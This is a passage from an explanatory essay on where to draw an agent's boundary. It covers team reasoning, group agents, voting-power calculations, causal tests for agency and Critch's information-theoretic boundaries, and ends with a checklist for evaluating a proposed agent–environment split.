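A traditional game theorist can reply that the colleague who does the minimum still earns more, whatever the other does. Gold and Sugden accept that this is true of what is best for *me*, but answer that both working hard is better for *us* than both doing the minimum. They say the two arguments start from different assumptions about who the agent is. Nobody can reason from both assumptions at once, and neither argument establishes which one to make. In terms of frames, the colleagues disagree about where to draw the boundary of the agent. But here the players draw the boundary in their own thinking, and it affects what they do.

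Another objection is that only individuals have minds, so expressions like "we want" make no literal sense. Gold and Sugden reply that their theory describes reasoning within individuals. It requires people to think in terms of "we", but doesn't require the group to exist as a separate being.

The lecture slides *Team Reasoning and Aggregate Agents* pose a dilemma for anyone who wants to derive a group agent from team reasoning. Sugden allows a team's objective to be autonomous, so a group of friends could act on a ranking that puts pubs above wine bars even though each of them prefers wine bars. If the team has such preferences of its own, they must satisfy the axioms of decision theory, such as completeness and transitivity, and the slides suggest that this will rarely happen. If the team has no preferences of its own, team reasoning creates no new agent, and the players are merely in a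 cooperative game, where binding agreements are possible.

The demand for full preferences seems too strong for simple cases. To work hard in the work game, the colleagues only have to agree that one outcome is best for them. Bacharach's version requires more, because a team that weighs ω needs numerical values for every outcome.

### Coalitions and group agents

A coalition doesn't need a goal, and its members don't need to know that they belong to it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more of a group agent. As Gold and Sugden explain Pettit's view, an agent must be able to form states that function as judgements or beliefs, and to take steps to keep them consistent. Two strangers who push a car together form a coalition and may reason as a team, but they are not a group agent in this sense.

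Pacuit and Roy take *The Economist* as an example of a group with its own objectives, following List and Pettit's book *Group Agency*. Its articles are unsigned, journalists often write them together, and the staff argue over the leading articles at weekly meetings. The magazine says it keeps its writers anonymous because it believes that what it prints matters more than who wrote it. The staff come and go, but these procedures give the magazine a continuing point of view.

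A majority vote alone does not provide this kind of consistency. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on whether to buy a building, whether to hire a manager, and whether to do both.

| | buy the building | hire a manager | do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's votes are consistent, but the majority approves each of the two purchases and rejects making both. As a coalition, the three members can force any record of votes, including a consistent one. To be a group agent in Pettit's sense, they would need a procedure for noticing and resolving the conflict.

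*Team Reasoning and Aggregate Agents* lists further differences between teams and group agents. The members of a group agent have to attribute beliefs and intentions to the group, which they can do only if they already share intentions, and the group has to last for some time. Two strangers, by contrast, can reason as a team during a single game.

| | Coalition | Team of team reasoners | Group agent |
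|---|---|---|---|
| What unites it | a modeller pools the choices | the members identify with it | the members maintain its aims and procedures |
| Does it have a goal? | not necessarily | yes | yes |
| Can it exist for one game only? | yes | yes | no |

The same distinction explains an apparent contradiction about how powerful superagents are. In a frame, a superagent can force everything its subagents can force, leaving aside agents with no possible environment. Yet the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit holds that a superagent may be weaker than its members, and gives the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much.

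Kulveit's superagent is the society, which has its own aims, rather than the coalition of all its members. Suppose one member owns a car. She can sell it, and so can the coalition, because its joint options include everything she could do. The society can't sell it, because its procedures only let it book rooms and order tea. If the worlds record who owns the car, the member can force something that the society cannot, so she is not a subagent of the society in Garrabrant's sense. The society is better described as a subagent of the coalition. If we move the members' private decisions into the environment, only their joint decisions about rooms and tea remain.

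### How often one vote decides

Ana cannot force either result under majority rule, but her vote decides the result whenever Ben and Cleo disagree. If Ben and Cleo each vote yes independently with probability 1/2, they disagree half the time.

The same calculation works for any committee with an odd number n of members. One vote decides the result if the other n − 1 votes split evenly, which has probability

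C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives 1/2 for 3 voters, 6/16 = 3/8 for 5, and about 0.08 for 101. In large committees, the chance falls with the square root of the number of voters, so four times as many voters halve it. None of these voters can force either result alone, but their votes do not all matter equally often.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure generalises this to other voting rules. It is the share of all possible combinations of the others' ballots in which a voter decides the result. The next table gives Ana's score under the rules from earlier sections, assuming the coin and the random choice of a voter are fair.

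| Rule | What Ana can force | How often her vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| majority | neither result | 1/2 |
| coin toss between majority rule and a random dictator | neither result | 5/12 |
| Cleo has a veto; otherwise one yes from Ana or Ben is enough | neither result | 1/4 |
| unanimity | failure | 1/4 |
| one yes is enough | passage | 1/4 |
| nobody counts her ballot | neither result | 0 |

Which rule is better for Ana can depend on whether we compare guarantees or odds. With a veto, she can force a motion to fail, but her vote matters only when Ben and Cleo both vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. Under majority rule, she can't guarantee any result, but her vote is decisive twice as often. Someone who needs to be certain of stopping a motion should prefer the veto, while majority rule is better for influencing as many results as possible over many votes.

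Members with unequal votes can have equal odds of deciding the result. In the earlier committee, where members hold 4, 3 and 2 votes and the quota is 5, each member does so half the time.

### When the chances are not even

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure weights every combination of ballots equally, which amounts to assuming that voters are independent and equally likely to vote either way. This is reasonable for comparing voting rules before anyone knows the motions or the voters' opinions, but it can be far off as a forecast. If Ben and Cleo each independently vote yes with probability 0.9, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so Ana's vote is decisive 18% of the time instead of 50%.

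The chance that one vote decides the outcome depends far more on how the others are inclined to vote in a large committee than in a small one. Among 101 voters, that chance is about 0.08 if each of the others votes yes with probability 1/2. It falls to about 0.01 if that probability is 0.6, and to below 10⁻²³ if it is 0.9.

How often Ana's vote decides the outcome also depends on whether the others vote independently. Suppose Ben and Cleo are each equally likely to vote yes or no, but Cleo always copies Ben. They never disagree, so Ana's vote never decides the outcome. If Cleo always votes against Ben, Ana's vote decides it every time. Both cases have the same voting rule and the same list of what each coalition could force if its members were free to vote as they liked.

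Frames do not yet include any of this. In the conclusion of their 2021 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work how a probability measure over environments would interact with the rest of the theory. With such a measure, a modeller could describe an agent as choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

Deleting duplicate columns doesn't change what an agent can guarantee, but it loses information needed to calculate odds. Once duplicates are deleted, Ana's matrix has the same three columns under majority rule, under the rule with Cleo's veto and under the rule with the coin toss. Treating these columns as equally likely would suggest that her vote decides a third of the time, which is wrong for all three rules. A modeller who wants odds must add up the probabilities of the columns that merge. Under majority rule, the column in which the others split would get probability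 1/2.

If the framework included probabilities, a remote possibility would have only a small effect. If the meteor in the umbrella example has a one-in-a-million chance of striking, an agent that chooses the umbrella still has a 0.999999 probability of ending up with it.

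## How to choose where the agent ends

The definition of a frame doesn't limit what can be an agent. In Rohin Shah's climate example, the atmosphere is the agent and the ice sheets are its environment.

| | ice sheets melt | ice sheets don't melt |
|---|---|---|
| traps sunlight | hot | neutral |
| lets it escape | neutral | cool |

We can read powers from this matrix as easily as from Ana's, and if we transpose it, the ice sheets become the agent. A critic could object that we can't use a theory this permissive to determine where any real agent ends.

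Shah agrees that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. He picked an unnatural example to make readers think about the rule. He answers the objection by saying that a frame takes choice as fundamental. Someone who already regards part of the world as making choices can use a frame to describe the situation from that part's point of view, but nobody can derive a frame directly from deterministic physical laws. He also warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. The usual model is no stricter about what counts as an agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* points out that swapping actions and observations turns any environment into an agent.

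The atmosphere's frame also wrongly treats melting as independent of trapped sunlight, which helps melt ice. Suppose the ice sheets melt exactly when the atmosphere traps sunlight. The environment then has a single option, "melt if it gets warm", and the only possible worlds are hot and cool. The atmosphere, which controlled nothing in the table, now controls whether the world is hot. A frame can therefore satisfy all the rules and still misdescribe the world, so some splits are better than others.

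### Agency relative to a reference frame

Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four commitments together a reference frame, which includes much more than a Cartesian frame does.

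In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A similar choice arises for a learning program that uses a neural network. The agent could include the whole network and the program's random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. This choice can even affect which policy is best for the program.

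These two examples differ in a Cartesian frame, which divides up choices instead of objects. The stick makes no choices, so if the person holds it in every column, the matrix is the same whether the stick belongs to the agent or the environment. The boundary matters only if the person has no stick in some columns. Similarly, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* doesn't require us to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, because a frame records only what the speaker can bring about. The placement of the random-number generator does matter, because the program can't force any result that depends on the number if the generator's output is part of the environment. Making the output part of the agent lets the program pick the number, which seems wrong if it has no way of doing so.

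The other three conditions raise similar problems:

- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, whereas a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. To draw this distinction in a causal model, we first have to choose the model's variables.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour at all is optimal for something that values every outcome equally.
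- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

The argument about goals is the most persuasive of these, because no record of behaviour, however long, can establish by itself that a system has a goal. It's less clear that the commitments are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues claim, since some ways of drawing a boundary may be better than others. Agency can also be relative without being a matter of opinion. A train's speed is relative to a frame of reference, but everyone who uses the same frame should measure the same speed. Likewise, once Ben and Cleo are in Ana's environment, it is a fact that she cannot force the motion to pass.

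One could also object that a different boundary just picks out a different system, so the answer should be expected to change. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. They leave open how to choose a reference frame.

### Looking for agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

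Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it goes left. Suppose an experimenter now changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. This response is evidence that the mouse's direction is a decision.

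In another experiment, the experimenter makes the chance of getting the cheese the same in every square. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so the mouse's goal was the cheese, and its position was only a means of getting it.

The atmosphere fails this test, because its gases would go on absorbing heat exactly as before even if heat somehow made ice sheets grow. Whether a thermostat passes depends on whether we include its history. The thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as usual if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is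 an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

To use the method, the modeller has to choose the variables and be able to change how each one responds to the others, in ways that any agent present can find out about. For a real committee, the modeller could make most of these changes only in thought experiments. To prove that the method identifies the right agents, Kenton and colleagues also assume that every agent always picks a best policy and breaks ties in a fixed order.

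Kenton and colleagues accept that their result depends on the choice of variables. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the method labels those effects as decisions. A model of the committee that includes the outcome of the vote but no ballots would therefore treat the outcome as a single decision.

### One agent or two

Sometimes two ways of drawing the agent's boundary are both right. An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward each action will bring. In a detailed model of this system, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one. Neither is trying to maximise the reward itself. Their coarser model leaves out the predictions and has only one agent, which does pursue the reward.

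They consider both models accurate but don't explain why the coarser one is legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) argues that the coarser model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if it faithfully represents the detailed model's causal relationships. The pair of parts can then count as one agent with a goal that neither part has.

However, not every split is legitimate. Kenton and colleagues show that if a modeller treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mechanism, a standard analysis of the model would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Someone who relied on this analysis to judge the system's safety would be looking for the wrong behaviour.

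### Boundaries that keep information in or out

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, looks for the boundaries of living systems, with examples that range from a cell membrane to a national border. He divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts: the system's interior Vₜ, which he calls its viscera, an active boundary Aₜ through which it acts, a passive boundary Pₜ through which it perceives, and the environment Eₜ. Two quantities measure how much information bypasses the boundary in one step:

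- infiltration: I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)
- exfiltration: I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows Z would learn about X from Y, or about Y from X. Infiltration is zero if knowing the environment's state doesn't improve our prediction of the system's next interior state and action once we know its present interior, actions and perceptions. Radiation that passes straight through a cell's membrane and damages its DNA would count as infiltration. Critch then combines the values for all the time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

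Critch also describes the system by a decision rule, which predicts its next interior state and action from Vₜ, Aₜ and Pₜ alone. Because the environment is not an input, the rule can fit perfectly only if infiltration is zero. He defines a living system as one whose decisions keep its boundary intact and its decision rule accurate.

To calculate these quantities, we need a complete description of the world's state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a starting distribution, and a proposed division into the four parts. The formulas only measure how well a proposed boundary holds, so someone has to propose one first.

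Garrabrant praised the proposal but questioned its starting point. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) distinguishes between dividing a collection of objects into an inside and an outside, and dividing the possible states of the world into independent factors. Every division of objects gives a division of states, but some divisions of states don't come from a division of objects. For example, suppose each possible world consists only of Ben's and Cleo's ballots. The obvious factors are the two ballots, but "Ben's ballot" and "whether the ballots agree" together also determine the world.

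| | Ben votes yes | Ben votes no |
|---|---|---|
| ballots agree | both yes | both no |
| ballots disagree | only Ben yes | only Cleo yes |

This agent controls whether the ballots agree, but we can't get its frame by putting one ballot inside the agent and the other outside. Garrabrant expects this greater generality to matter for genes, memes and algorithms, which have no obvious physical outline. Critch replied that he also wants to include boundaries, such as social ones, that don't follow the division of the world into physical objects. The two agreed that their terms needed work. Garrabrant also doubts that every part of a boundary belongs clearly to either action or perception.

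It is also hard to draw the line around an agent that moves. Suppose we describe a pond with one set of variables for each cubic centimetre of water, and a fish swims left or right depending on where it sees food. No fixed set of cubic centimetres always contains the fish and nothing else. We could instead use variables that follow the fish, such as its skin temperature, but to define them we must already know what counts as the fish.

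Infiltration also depends on how the environment actually varies. An environment that never changes provides no new information, so infiltration is zero wherever we draw the line. Kenton and colleagues' experiments are better in this respect because the experimenter changes the world and watches for a response.

### Choosing a split for a purpose

We could also choose whichever split is most useful. Abel and colleagues mention this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as one possible principle for choosing a reference frame. Under this principle, a football manager can treat the team as the agent while the goalkeeper's trainer treats the goalkeeper as the agent, and neither is mistaken. The atmosphere is a poor choice of agent because we can already predict its behavior using physics, and nobody can advise it or hold it responsible.

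Jørgensen and colleagues develop a version of this idea for prediction. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. The members needn't think of themselves as a group, so a school of fish avoiding a predator might qualify. This standard is too easy to meet if we may choose any goal, because valuing all outcomes equally fits any behaviour and so gives no informative predictions. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rest of the model.

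A purely practical standard is weak because people can have bad purposes. A manager who wants to avoid blame would find it useful to treat his own signature as part of the environment, because in that frame he could do nothing to stop a contract. His purpose can determine which question he asks, but if he was free to refuse to sign, he had that option whatever his purpose, and the frame leaves it out.

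The three approaches can work together. Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to choose the variables, and a purpose is a good basis for choosing them. Once the variables are fixed, experiments can show that some splits are wrong. If more than one split remains, as with the actor-critic system, the choice depends on what we want to know.

### Three questions about one committee

In the committee example, the causal tests don't determine which members to count as the agent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each act only on what they have seen and remember. Then no outside influence bypasses any member's perceptions, so none bypasses the combined perceptions of a pair or of all three. Every coalition therefore has a sound boundary by Critch's measure.

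Kenton and colleagues' method distinguishes agents by what they want. It can tell the three members apart if they want different things. But if all three care only about the same result, it would assign all their ballots to one agent, even if they had never met. Kenton and colleagues found this problem in a model of a person and a robot that share a goal. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it.

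Which split we should use therefore depends on the question. A forecaster wants to know whether the motion will pass under majority rule. Suppose Ana and Ben always settle their votes together, both voting yes with probability 0.6 and both voting no otherwise, while Cleo independently votes yes with probability 0.2. The pair decides the result, so the motion passes with probability 0.6. A forecaster who treats Ana and Ben as independent voters, each with a 0.6 chance of voting yes, gets

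0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.456.

The forecaster should therefore treat the pair as one unit. Treating the whole committee as one rational agent could lead to a different mistake. The committee approved buying a building and approved hiring a manager, but refused to do both, which a rational agent wouldn't do.

Ana's adviser needs a frame whose rows are the things Ana herself can do. An adviser who used the pair's frame would tell her that she can get the motion passed, as if she controlled Ben's vote too. If she can phone Ben before the vote, the rows should include calling him, and the columns should include the ways he might respond. Advice about a series of votes raises the same question as Professor Procrastinate's case, which is whether Ana's later choices belong to the agent asking for advice now.

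An auditor holding the committee to account needs the frame of the whole committee. Suppose all three members voted for a disastrous motion. Each can truthfully say that they couldn't have stopped it alone, and that it would have passed without their vote. In the members' separate frames, nobody controlled the result, but the three together did, so the committee can't use the same excuse. The auditor can also hold each member responsible for their own ballot, which the member does control if the worlds are full records of the vote. If a court could have annulled the vote, the committee is answerable for letting the motion through to the court, but it couldn't guarantee the final result. Whether the committee can bear responsibility as a body also depends on whether it is a group agent, with procedures for reviewing and correcting its own decisions.

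### A checklist for a proposed split

A modeller can check four things before relying on the guarantees in a matrix.

1. **Each option is open whatever the other side does.** "Wear the gas mask" fails this test if somebody else may already be wearing it, whereas "reach for the mask" passes. Kenton and colleagues have a similar rule for variables, that no value of one should exclude a value of another.
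2. **The frame states what the agent sees before it chooses.** In Matching Pennies, for example, Bob controls the result only if he sees the other coin first.
3. **No possible environment is missing.** Leaving out the court makes the committee look as if it controls the final result. If the modeller leaves out a column on purpose, any guarantee should come with the assumption, as in "if no court intervenes". Extra columns that couldn't really occur have the opposite effect and can hide a power that the agent has.
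4. **The worlds record the choices that matter.** If they record only whether a motion passed, nobody can use them to work out what Ana and Ben could do together from what each can do alone.
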